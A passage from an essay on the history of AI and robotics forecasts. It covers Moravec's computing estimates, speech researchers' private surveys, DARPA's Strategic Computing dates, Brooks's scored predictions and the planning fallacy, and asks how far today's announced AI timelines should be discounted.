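Lighthill noticed that programs succeeded when their builders had put in a lot of human knowledge about one problem. He considered this a serious setback for AI, because the intelligence came from the builders. He also reported a general view that learning systems able to handle a large body of knowledge would not appear before 2000.

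Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he mentioned Lighthill's report only in passing, but he called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and said that almost their entire craft was fighting it. In the robot example, a rule that rejects all but two of the ten moves at each step cuts the 12-step search from a trillion plans to 4,096, which take about four seconds to search.

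One of Michie's examples was DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Lighthill also admired. It worked out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. One ether had 11,428,365 possible structures. The program's chemical rules and one kind of measurement reduced them to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one.

Another example was John McCarthy's puzzle of using 31 dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries every arrangement soon has too many to check, and on a larger board no computer could finish. But the dominoes can't cover the board, because the two missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one black and one white square. Michie admitted that nobody knew how to make a program find an idea like this for itself.

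Speech recognition avoided the combinatorial explosion with the approximation that the probability of each word depends only on the word before it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^18 possible six-word sentences. Under this approximation, a program can work through the sentence from left to right and keep, for each of the 1,000 words, only the most probable sequence that ends in it. It can safely drop the others, because any next word would change the probabilities of all sequences ending in the same word by the same factor. Each new position takes a million comparisons, so the whole sentence takes about five million, and a sentence twice as long takes about twice the work.

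James Baker's Dragon system searched in this way in 1974. On a computer a billion times as fast, a program that checked every possible sentence could have handled sentences only three words longer. So Lighthill was right that speed alone would not help the old methods. But he also believed that programs could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. By 1992 programs were doing this with several thousand words.

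Vision had no similar shortcut for a long time. In 1990 Dragutin Petkovic complained that the understanding of vision lagged behind the hardware, and he contrasted the field with computer graphics (Petkovic and Wilder). Graphics programs turn a description of a scene into a picture, the reverse of what a vision program does. Both fields had access to the same improving chips, but engineers understood graphics well and put it to practical use.

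### Moravec's estimate

Hans Moravec, whose robot cart at Stanford got lost among shadows, thought the main problem was a lack of computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, then the usual computer in AI laboratories.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million points. From the thickness of the visual part of the brain, he estimated that it performs about 1,000 simple operations on each image, such as picking out edges, and handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for each operation, so it was at least 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec allowed for operations that a computer could skip and lowered the figure to about 100,000. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take a computer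 about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10.

He thought $1,000 of parts, bought in bulk, would already make a machine almost as good as a PDP-10. He expected computing to become 1,000 times cheaper in ten years, so that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986.

He was too optimistic about both the starting price and the rate of improvement. By his own later figures, $1,000 first bought a computer running a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), about the speed of a PDP-10, in 1990. Computing power also doubled only every 18 months to two years, an improvement of 30 to 100 times in a decade. $1 million first bought a trillion operations a second, his 1976 requirement, sometime between 1998 and 2004, which gives a slip ratio of 2.2 to 2.8.

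Moravec kept revising the forecast, and recorded the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| Forecast made | Operations a second for a whole brain | Expected date | Kind of computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 trillion | about 1986 | $1 million of parts |
| late 1970s | 1 trillion | about 2000 | supercomputer |
| mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030 | $10,000 |
| late 1990s | 100 trillion | about 2030 | $1,000 |

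Over 22 years, Moravec pushed his predicted date back by about 44 years, partly because he raised the computing power required a hundredfold and partly because he kept lowering the price at which he thought people would use the machines.

Moravec's last estimate has held up well as a hardware forecast. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card with about that speed for $1,999.

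Whether the retina is a good guide to the rest of the brain is much less certain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg estimated the computing power needed in a different way and got a figure 100 times as high. A hundredfold error would shift the date by only 10 to 13 years at the usual pace, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings.

### The thirty-year stall

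Moravec also had an explanation for why AI progressed so little while computers improved so quickly. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he pointed out that the machines AI researchers used cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. Spending on each computer fell about as fast as computing became cheaper, so a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Personal computers then reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997, and programs soon began to read print, take dictation and steer cars.

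The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess, image analysis and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they knew these needed a lot of computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, and faster computers might not help with those. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest.

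Moravec assumed that 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would take 20 years to reach human-level AI. He calculated that ten researchers, each with $10 million a year of computing, would have enough computing power after 14 years, but he doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error. He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress, though he accepted that larger systems would need much more experimenting and data gathering.

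Computers 100 times as powerful would have given AI researchers in 1976 roughly the machines of 1986 to 1989. In 1989, IBM's system for continuous speech was still far too slow to keep up with a speaker, even on a large mainframe, so no plausible budget would have met the Delphi panel's forecast of dictation in offices by 1978.

Researchers also could not always use the computing power they had. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so much time passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation.

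### McCarthy's test

McCarthy read Moravec's 1976 essay within weeks and doubted its conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he argued that existing ideas might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that the computers of the day might be enough with the right programs.

He suggested a way to settle the matter. If a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times slower than the eye, it could do a tenth of a second's worth of seeing in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If slow computers were the only obstacle, he should have been able to show a program that understood one picture after running over a weekend, but nobody had such a program.

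McCarthy was right that a program for recognising objects could have run, very slowly, on the computers of 1976. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 uses about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to name the object in a photograph, which a 1-MIPS computer could do in about 23 minutes. The computer would also have had to keep fetching the network's 60 million parameters from disk, because they would have filled a PDP-10's memory about 200 times over.

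But nobody could have produced that program then. Learning from a photograph takes about three times as much arithmetic as naming what is in it, and the network went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times:

1.4 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 450,000 trillion operations

At 1 MIPS, this training would take about 14,000 years. Moravec's estimates for the eye and brain covered the computing needed to see, but not to learn to see. By 1998 he had noticed the difference and expected large computers at the factory to train programs that much smaller computers in robots would run.

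Computing does not explain the whole delay before 2012 either. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than ten trillion operations a second. At that speed, the training would have taken about 13 hours, or perhaps a few days at the lower speeds that real programs usually reach. But the labelled photographs did not exist until 2009, and few vision researchers believed in neural networks enough to ask for a $6 million computer.

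### Moravec's paradox

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how AI researchers were surprised when they connected cameras and arms to their computers around 1970. Reasoning programs could work about as well and as fast as college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had chess computers at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only complex and unreliable machines to move the pieces. The observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than formal reasoning is now called Moravec's paradox.

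He explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of work and got every digit after the 527th wrong, whereas by 1989 a computer had calculated more than a billion. People therefore misjudge difficulty, because the skills that use the most computing in the brain feel effortless to them.

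Michie had made a similar point in 1973. He wrote that every adult is a grandmaster at walking around and handling objects but does not know it, because the skill comes from a lifetime of unconscious practice. He thought going to the Moon and back was easier for a computer than going to the tobacconist and back. The Apollo computer worked with a few equations in a predictable world, while a robot on its way to the shop might find the stairs blocked or the door locked.

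The paradox helps explain why forecasts for vision and robots were so wrong. A forecaster who saw a program solve calculus problems in the 1960s could reasonably expect programs to recognise a cup soon afterwards. But evolutionary age is a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire skills. Sight is far older than language, yet programs could name everyday objects in photographs about ten years before they could hold a good conversation. How many examples programs had to learn from may have mattered at least as much as evolutionary age.

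### What each field was waiting for

In the same 1998 paper, Moravec described how text-reading programs changed as computers became faster. At about 10 MIPS, in the late 1980s, engineers wrote the rules for recognising parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later programs learned everything from examples. Programmers can't find good values for a program's many adjustable settings by hand, so finding them takes computing power.

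Speech recognition also needed both computing power and data. Kurzweil called dictation "hungry for MIPs", and Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits. It was trained on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. Hannun notes that both computing and data grew exponentially through the 2010s.

In machine vision, labelled photographs and graphics processors made the breakthrough of 2012 possible, and many researchers continued to design special networks for each task. New Savanna (2026) quotes a researcher who had spent months at Oxford building human insight into the structure of his networks. In early 2021 a much simpler system beat his networks because it was trained with far more computing power. He soon came across Moravec's 1976 essay, which he thought had been right.

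### Would computing power have predicted the dates?

A forecaster in 1976 could have ignored the researchers' optimism and extrapolated the trend in the price of computing. A PDP-10 cost about $1 million and ran at about 1 MIPS. Harpy needed 28 MIPS to keep up with a speaker. For a $3,000 personal computer to reach that speed, computing per dollar would have to increase about 9,300-fold, or 13 doublings. With a doubling every 18 months to two years, this would happen between 1996 and 2002. The table also applies the calculation to Moravec's 1976 figure for vision and his 1991 figure for a general-purpose robot.

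| Task | Computing assumed | When a $3,000 computer would supply it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous speech | 28 MIPS | 1996–2002 | continuous dictation on sale in 1997 |
| Human-like vision | 100,000 MIPS | 2014–2026 | programs could name everyday objects by 2012 |
| General-purpose robot | 1,000 MIPS | 2004–2013 | not available in 2026 |

For speech and vision, this is much better than most forecasts from the time, but the agreement is partly luck. Harpy handled only a small artificial grammar, and personal computers in 1997 had over 100 MIPS. The 2012 vision network was trained on graphics processors about 30 times as powerful as the table assumes. Those processors were affordable because millions of people bought them to play games.

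The method is also little help in predicting whether anyone will want the result. Computers kept improving quickly in the early 2000s, but speech recognisers did not improve nearly as fast, and most people still typed. Masakazu Ejiri of Hitachi was roughly right in 1990 about how fast processors would become, but not about the vision problems they would solve.

Robots are the clearest case in which more computing power did not keep the schedule. In 1991 Moravec expected mass-produced general-purpose robots to arrive between 2000 and 2010. He thought they would assemble products, clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients, and would need a computer running a billion operations a second. Any recent phone is far more powerful than that, but the robots have not arrived. Even measured against the 2010 date, the slip ratio is at least 35 ÷ 19, or about 1.8.

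### The missing data for robots

Robots now have the computing power that Moravec wanted, but little data to learn from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. People had written that text for other reasons, and companies could collect it cheaply. But hardly anyone records the movements and forces involved in folding a shirt unless they are paid to.

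Many companies pay people to operate robots remotely or to wear recording devices while they work. An hour of work produces at most an hour of data, so matching Goldberg's figure would take about 880 million hours. At $20 an hour, wages would come to about $18 billion, not counting the cost of any robots. The largest technology companies each spend more than that on data centres in a year.

The start-up Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is about 31 years, or 1/3,000 of Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. If the company doubled its collection rate every year, it would reach that figure in about 11 years.

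Video is far more plentiful. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, so 100,000 years' worth arrives in a little over three years. But video does not record how hard a hand is gripping, as Rodney Brooks has stressed, and a program has to work out three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. Companies that rely on video expect robots to learn from it what a task looks like, and then to need far fewer recordings that include forces and movements.

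Simulation can also produce almost any quantity of practice. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2024 that a simulated humanoid could get a year's practice in about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, ten processors would produce 100,000 years of practice in about a year. Robots have learned to walk and keep their balance this way, because simulators reproduce a rigid foot on a floor fairly well. They are much worse at reproducing a wet plate or an inside-out sleeve.

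Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell for narrow jobs, then collecting data while they worked. Waymo's cars and the parcel-sorting robots of a company he co-founded already do this. The approach fits the history of the field well, since customers' payments fund the data collection. It is also slow, and data from sorting parcels teaches a robot little about working in a kitchen.

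The comparison with text probably overstates how much data robots need, because they can use models trained on other material. The robot that Physical Intelligence showed tidying unfamiliar homes in April 2025 was trained on only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, along with data from other robots, pictures and text. In November 2026, the language model that did best at controlling a simulated humanoid was a general-purpose one. Google DeepMind's success with car parts that month came on a real production line, but measuring how much it depended on robot recordings would require testing the same model trained on fewer of them.

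## Did the people who set the dates believe them?

Shortages of computing power and data help explain why the machines came late, but not why people who knew about the shortages still announced early dates. Some were asking for money, but others had little to gain and were wrong anyway.

### How Strategic Computing got its dates

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested what became the Strategic Computing programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981. Kahn thought that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that useful military machines would follow if DARPA paid for the research. In September 1982 he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, and expected only one or two military systems to make much progress in that time.

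Cooper liked the idea and sounded out members of Congress and their aides, who told him that such a sum needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal. According to Roland and Shiman, he wanted a target date for each military system, with milestones to show Congress that the programme was on course. He was also willing to cite Japan's Fifth Generation project as a reason for new money, although he had concluded that it was no major threat to the United States.

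Kahn thought that nobody could predict when research would produce results. He said it was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Engineers could plan the Apollo moon landings step by step because they already knew roughly how to get there. According to the Good Science Project, Kahn also thought it rather futile to specify the military uses of research beforehand.

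In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, to rewrite the plan. She built it around three military systems. Kahn found her version "inflammatory", but under pressure from Cooper he agreed to supply the missing dates, on condition that the plan named no author. He asked outside experts where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough funding, and asked them to be ambitious but realistic. Most of them came from the circle of researchers that DARPA supported.

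The experts may well have believed the dates, which were not simply invented. But they had described what was possible with enough money, some of which they stood to receive, and Congress took their answers as a schedule. The plan warned that its charts were not a closed timetable. An earlier draft had contained two diagrams, a pyramid of research fields and a timeline. Roland and Shiman think computer scientists could accept the pyramid while Congress saw what it wanted in the timeline.

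### Warnings from inside the field

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (quoted in Muehlhauser). He worried that the new enthusiasm would again lead to disappointment.

Two years later, at a panel at the main American AI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case. He imagined that in five years Strategic Computing's vehicles and the Fifth Generation project would have failed, every start-up would have closed, and researchers would be renaming their projects to hide the connection with AI. Some people already called this an "AI winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records that he did not think it very likely. But much of it happened. DARPA cancelled its land vehicle in 1988, many AI companies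 failed, and Japan's project ended in 1992 with little commercial success.

The panel disagreed about who was exaggerating. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who built one of the first commercially successful expert systems, said customers were usually cautious and he was often the one describing a grander role for the software. Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought the people running the government's AI projects were level-headed. He expected many failures, but enough successes to keep the funding coming.

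Winston's explanation fits the 1970s better than the years that followed. By 1984 money was plentiful. Roger Schank of Yale told the panel that a DARPA representative had complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it on. Yet expectations were higher than ever, so scarce funding cannot be the only cause of exaggeration.

### Forecasts by people with something to sell

Companies had an obvious reason to publish large numbers, and many of the forecasts with the largest errors came from them or from analysts who followed them. One was the forecast of a $2 billion market when Kurzweil's company was preparing its VoiceWriter. More recently, according to Brooks, the head of a humanoid robot company said that such robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, which would need roughly a thousand times as many humanoids as the world's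 makers shipped in 2025.

Forecasts of how many robots American factories would have in 1990 give a rough test of how much the sales motive mattered. Joseph Engelberger, who sold robots, gave a figure four times too high. So did the Delphi panel of 1982, most of whose members worked for companies that bought robots. The robot makers' trade association was closer, at 2 to 2.7 times too high. Hunt and Hunt, who didn't sell robots, were 1.4 to 2.7 times too high. A sales motive may explain part of the difference between Engelberger and the Hunts, but it can't explain why the buyers were as wrong as he was.

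Some sellers also try to lower expectations. Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which several heads of humanoid robot companies said their industry was overhyped. One compared today's robots to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

### What speech researchers thought in private

The best evidence of researchers' real opinions comes from Roger Moore, who began surveying them in 1997 at a speech recognition workshop run by the engineering society IEEE. He gave attendees twelve statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive", and asked them to name the year each would become true or answer "never". The forms were anonymous unless people were willing to discuss their answers (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). About 45% of the 180 attendees returned one.

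Moore presented the results on the spot, and they were surprisingly negative. After much discussion of how funding agencies might react, the organisers agreed not to publish them. They came out only in 2005, with those of a second survey. In October 1997 Bill Gates had publicly predicted that the industry would perfect speech recognition within ten years. The researchers privately estimated that machines would match an average human transcriber in 2020.

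Moore repeated the survey every six years. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares the results of all five surveys. The table gives the median year given in response to the original twelve statements, and the last column shows the average yearly change in that median since the previous survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" | Years the median moved per year elapsed |
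|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 1.7 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 1.3 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | −0.5 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 0.8 |

If the researchers had kept to their dates, the last column would show 0. A value of 1 means that the events stayed as far in the future as before, and a higher value means that they moved further away. From 1997 to 2009 the median date moved 18 years later, or 1.5 years for every year that passed. Over all 24 years it moved 20 years, or about 0.8 a year.

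The researchers' private forecasts also slipped, even though the organisers had thought them too gloomy to publish. In both 1997 and 2003, the most common answers were dates about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. In 2009, Moore found no connection between how long people had worked in the field and how optimistic they were.

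Answers to single statements show different kinds of error:

- **Dictation on most new PCs.** The 1997 median was 2000, and nobody answered "never". Microsoft built dictation into Windows in 2007, which gives a slip ratio of 10 ÷ 3, or 3.3. Many people at the 1997 workshop had been sure that dictation would be available, but doubted how many would choose to use it.
- **Booking flights by voice.** The 1997 respondents expected automatic booking over the telephone to be normal by 2007. By 2015 the median was 2032 and 41% said "never", because websites had turned out to be easier to use.
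- **Matching an average transcriber.** The median was 2020 in 1997 and 2030 in 2015. In December 2015, the month of that year's workshop, Xuedong Huang of Microsoft predicted perfect understanding of speech within five years. If Microsoft's benchmark result of 2017 counts as a match, the 1997 respondents were three years too cautious.
- **A ten-minute telephone chat with a machine that the caller takes for a person.** The median was 2050 in the first three surveys, and in 1997 30% answered "never". Voice systems built on language models can probably already do this with a caller who isn't suspicious, more than twenty years early.

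The last two errors matter because exaggeration for money should make forecasts too early, not too late. The researchers seem to have been honestly unsure, and most of them did not foresee a change of method.

From 2003, Moore also included statements based on Ray Kurzweil's books, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the median for each survey, and "never" means that more than half of the respondents chose it.

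| Statement | Kurzweil | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text is created by dictation | 2009 | 2100 | never | 2050 | 2050 |
| An intelligent answering machine talks to callers | 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Most routine business is done with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between callers | 2000s | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
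| People mostly use computers by gesture and conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Pocket listening machines help people with hearing loss | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |

The researchers were much closer on dictated text, which is still a minority of what people write. Moore and Marxer's earlier *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, written after the 2015 survey, reported one respondent's view that accuracy was only part of the problem, because people are often not good at expressing themselves clearly and precisely. Kurzweil and the researchers were both wrong about translating telephones. Samsung began selling a phone that translates calls in January 2024, more than a decade after Kurzweil's date but six years before the researchers' first estimate. Kurzweil was right about listening machines, as Google released a phone app in 2019 that shows live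 captions of nearby speech.

It's hard to say whether Kurzweil believed his date for dictated text. He had founded a dictation company, so he had a reason to promote the technology. But he was still defending the forecast in 2010, nine years after the company that bought his went bankrupt. He may have been protecting his reputation as a forecaster, though he could have done that more easily by conceding one miss out of 147 predictions.

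The 2021 survey is weaker evidence than the others. Moore and Marxer found it surprisingly hard to get answers, although many people attended the workshop online. Only 21 people replied, so two or three unusual answers can move a median by years. Of these, 62% gave their names, compared with 22% in 1997. Moore and Marxer took this as a sign of careful answers, but it may also mean that mostly confident people replied, which would help explain why "never" almost disappeared as an answer. Leaving this survey out hardly changes the overall trend. From 1997 to 2015 the median moved 15 years in 18, again about 0.8 a year.

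### A sceptic's forecasts

Rodney Brooks had no reason to exaggerate how soon driverless cars and humanoid robots would arrive. He had criticised the hype about both, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. In January 2018 he published dated forecasts about cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Some give a year by which something will happen, and others say it will happen no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050.

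In August 2026 Brooks scored seven more of his forecasts, some more than a year before they were due, which left 19 open. He has said that his forecasts held up pretty well but that overall he was a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had found him very pessimistic.

His errors are clearest where he expected other people to act. He predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. He had assumed that governments would see the coming shortage of carers and pay for the basic research, but they did not, and he now thinks such robots are much further away. He also predicted that no robot would carry parcels from a van into a house before 2028, and now expects that to take much longer. He said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

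Brooks counts all three as correct, because "no earlier than 2028" remains true if the event happens in 2028, in 2080 or never. A forecast worded this way can't be wrong for being too optimistic, which seems to be the mistake he made. His forecasts with a "by" date are a harder test. One said that by 2031 a major city would ban human drivers and parking from a large area to make way for driverless cars. He now seriously doubts that this will happen even by 2032, as hardly any city has considered the idea.

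His scoring is open to dispute in other places:

- He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and counts large language models as that thing. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own description of them makes clear.
- He does not count his 2032 date for driverless taxis as wrong, because remote staff help Waymo's cars. If Waymo's service in San Francisco counts, it came eight years early, a ratio of 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.4.
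- In August 2026 he relaxed this rule for another forecast, that 50 large American cities would not have such services before 2028, and allowed cars with remote staff to count. This cost him nothing, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong. Under the same rule, the 2032 forecast has already failed.
- He marked himself too optimistic for predicting that by 2025 people could use a conversational agent with long-term context. ChatGPT had been able to draw on earlier conversations since that spring, so he could have claimed this one.

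Brooks did much better than the executives on his list. None of their 18 forecasts due by the end of 2025 came true on time. But he was too optimistic about robots, his own specialty, despite his reasons to doubt the industry. Those reasons may also have made him too pessimistic about taxis.

### The planning fallacy

Schank told the 1984 panel that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He added that he might not solve them in fifty.

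Schank probably meant what he said, since he was talking to a colleague, not a funder. His group was working on programs that understood stories. If that was the goal, language models had largely reached it by 2023, using very different methods from his. In that case, his first estimate was about a fifth of the time needed, and the fifty years he mentioned in 1984 look slightly too long.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the planning fallacy, a term that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a study published in 1994, Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students, who were not trying to win a grant or sell a product, expected to need 34 days on average and took about 56, a slip ratio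 of 1.6. When they estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, their average was 49 days, still a week too short.

The usual explanation is that people estimate by imagining the steps of the job and adding up the time for each. They leave out illnesses, broken computers and supervisors on holiday because each is unlikely, but something of the kind usually happens. If a project has eight stages, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is 43%. A stage that goes badly can also add months, while one that goes well saves a few days at most. Brooks had forecast that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. When this did not happen, he wrote that outside events affect new technology all the time and usually delay it.

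Knowing about past delays doesn't seem to prevent unrealistic schedules. Ohlander told the 1984 panel that he had spent about three years at a Navy command that bought electronic systems, and that practically every project there involving computers had run into trouble. Many went over budget or were delivered late. He sensibly concluded that AI projects would have failures too. But his agency was by then following a ten-year plan that set dates for machines nobody yet knew how to build.

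The planning fallacy does not explain every missed date. It concerns people's own projects, and Buehler's group found that people tended to be too pessimistic when they estimated how long someone else would take. An analyst who forecast how many robots other companies would buy was not planning anything, and was more likely to go wrong by assuming that a few years of rapid growth would continue. The planning fallacy also applies to work whose steps the planner can list, such as writing a thesis. A July 1983 draft of the Strategic Computing plan acknowledged that success would depend on technological breakthroughs. Kahn objected to Cooper's dates because no one can estimate the time needed for a step that nobody has thought of.

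Incentives can also make announced dates too early even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose five research teams estimate how long a machine will take to build, and their answers are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years. The average, 10, is correct. A funder who prefers quick results picks the team that said 6, and its estimate becomes the public date. The project takes 10 years, a slip ratio of 1.7. With more teams competing, the earliest estimate will usually be earlier still.

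## How should these precedents change our view of AI timelines announced today?

In October 2025 OpenAI announced dates for automating its own research. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028. Strategic Computing and the driverless cars promised for 2021 give us good reason to doubt such dates. It is harder to say how much, because the record of older forecasts is patchy and some recent advances came sooner than forecast.

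### The case for a discount

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy was to look at how similar projects had turned out before considering the details of one's own. For speech recognition, machine vision and robotics, this means multiplying the forecast time, because many predicted events in these fields took 1.5 to 3 times as long as forecasters had allowed. Some took longer, and few came early.

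Bad luck probably doesn't explain the missed forecasts, because the forecasters had little in common. Engelberger sold robots, most of the 1982 Delphi panel worked for companies that bought them, and Gordon Bell had nothing to promote. They wrote in different decades about machines that worked in different ways.

The causes of the delays remain. Companies still choose the conditions of their demonstrations, customers still need machines that rarely fail, and funders choosing among honest estimates still tend to pick an early one. A company may have good reasons to think it will do better this time, but outsiders can seldom check them. The firms that promised driverless cars for 2021 also had reasons, and some of the best engineers in the field, but they missed that date.

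The best evidence for discounting announced timelines comes from forecasts collected before their outcomes were known. Brooks's list of predictions about driverless vehicles stops at 2017, when most of the dates were still in the future, and none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true on time. These misses are closer to one independent case than to 18, because the companies relied on much the same technology and read each other's announcements, so when one was late, nearly all were. The chance of 18 misses would be 1 in 262,144 if the forecasts were independent and each as likely to be early as late, but that figure overstates the evidence. Counted by independent cases, the three fields supply only five or six: dictation, factory vision, factory robots, household robots, driverless vehicles and perhaps radiology.

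### What the record leaves out

Missed forecasts make better stories than accurate ones. Minsky's disputed prediction of a human-level machine in three to eight years still circulates, while few people outside speech research know that the Harpy system met its five-year targets on time.

Selective retelling can make past forecasts look worse than they were. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions, of which half come true on time and half take three times as long as forecast. The average slip ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) is 2. If later writers retell 40 of the 50 misses but only 5 of the 50 successes, 89% of the predictions their readers see will be misses, and the average ratio will be 2.8. We can't correct for this bias because nobody knows what proportions of real misses and successes get retold.

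Pending cases distort the average in the other direction. Suppose four companies each promise a product within five years, and the products take 4, 6, 15 and 20 years. The ratios of actual to promised time are 0.8, 1.2, 3 and 4, which average 2.25. After ten years, only two products are finished, and their ratios average 1. Including the two pending products at their ratio so far, 10 ÷ 5 = 2, raises the average to 1.5, which is still well below 2.25.

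If some predicted events never happen, the average delay cannot be calculated. Travellers were expected to book flights by talking to a machine, for example, but used websites instead. The median delay is safer because it does not depend on how late the latest cases turn out to be.

Very long forecasts have the opposite problem. A forecast made in 2016 for 2051 can be scored in 2026 only if it came true early, so the long forecasts that people can score today make their authors look too cautious.

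A more serious objection is that early and present AI may not belong in one reference class. Most early systems depended on hand-written rules, and their builders were short of computing power and data. Companies now train general models on huge amounts of text, pictures and code, and can measure progress every few months. A forecast that extends a measured trend is more like Bell's accurate forecast of a computer's price than his forecast about speech.

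A new method does not by itself exempt a forecast from these precedents. Carmakers set their missed dates for driverless cars after the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, and Hinton's prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years also came after it. The kind of task probably matters more. A program that writes text or code reaches users through computers they already own, whereas a robot or a car has to be manufactured and then work in unpredictable surroundings.

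### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in the forecasts on those questions, but forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. Prieto doubted that all of these measures were good indicators of AI progress, since the supercomputers in one ranking mostly ran scientific simulations.

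Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior AI professionals, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
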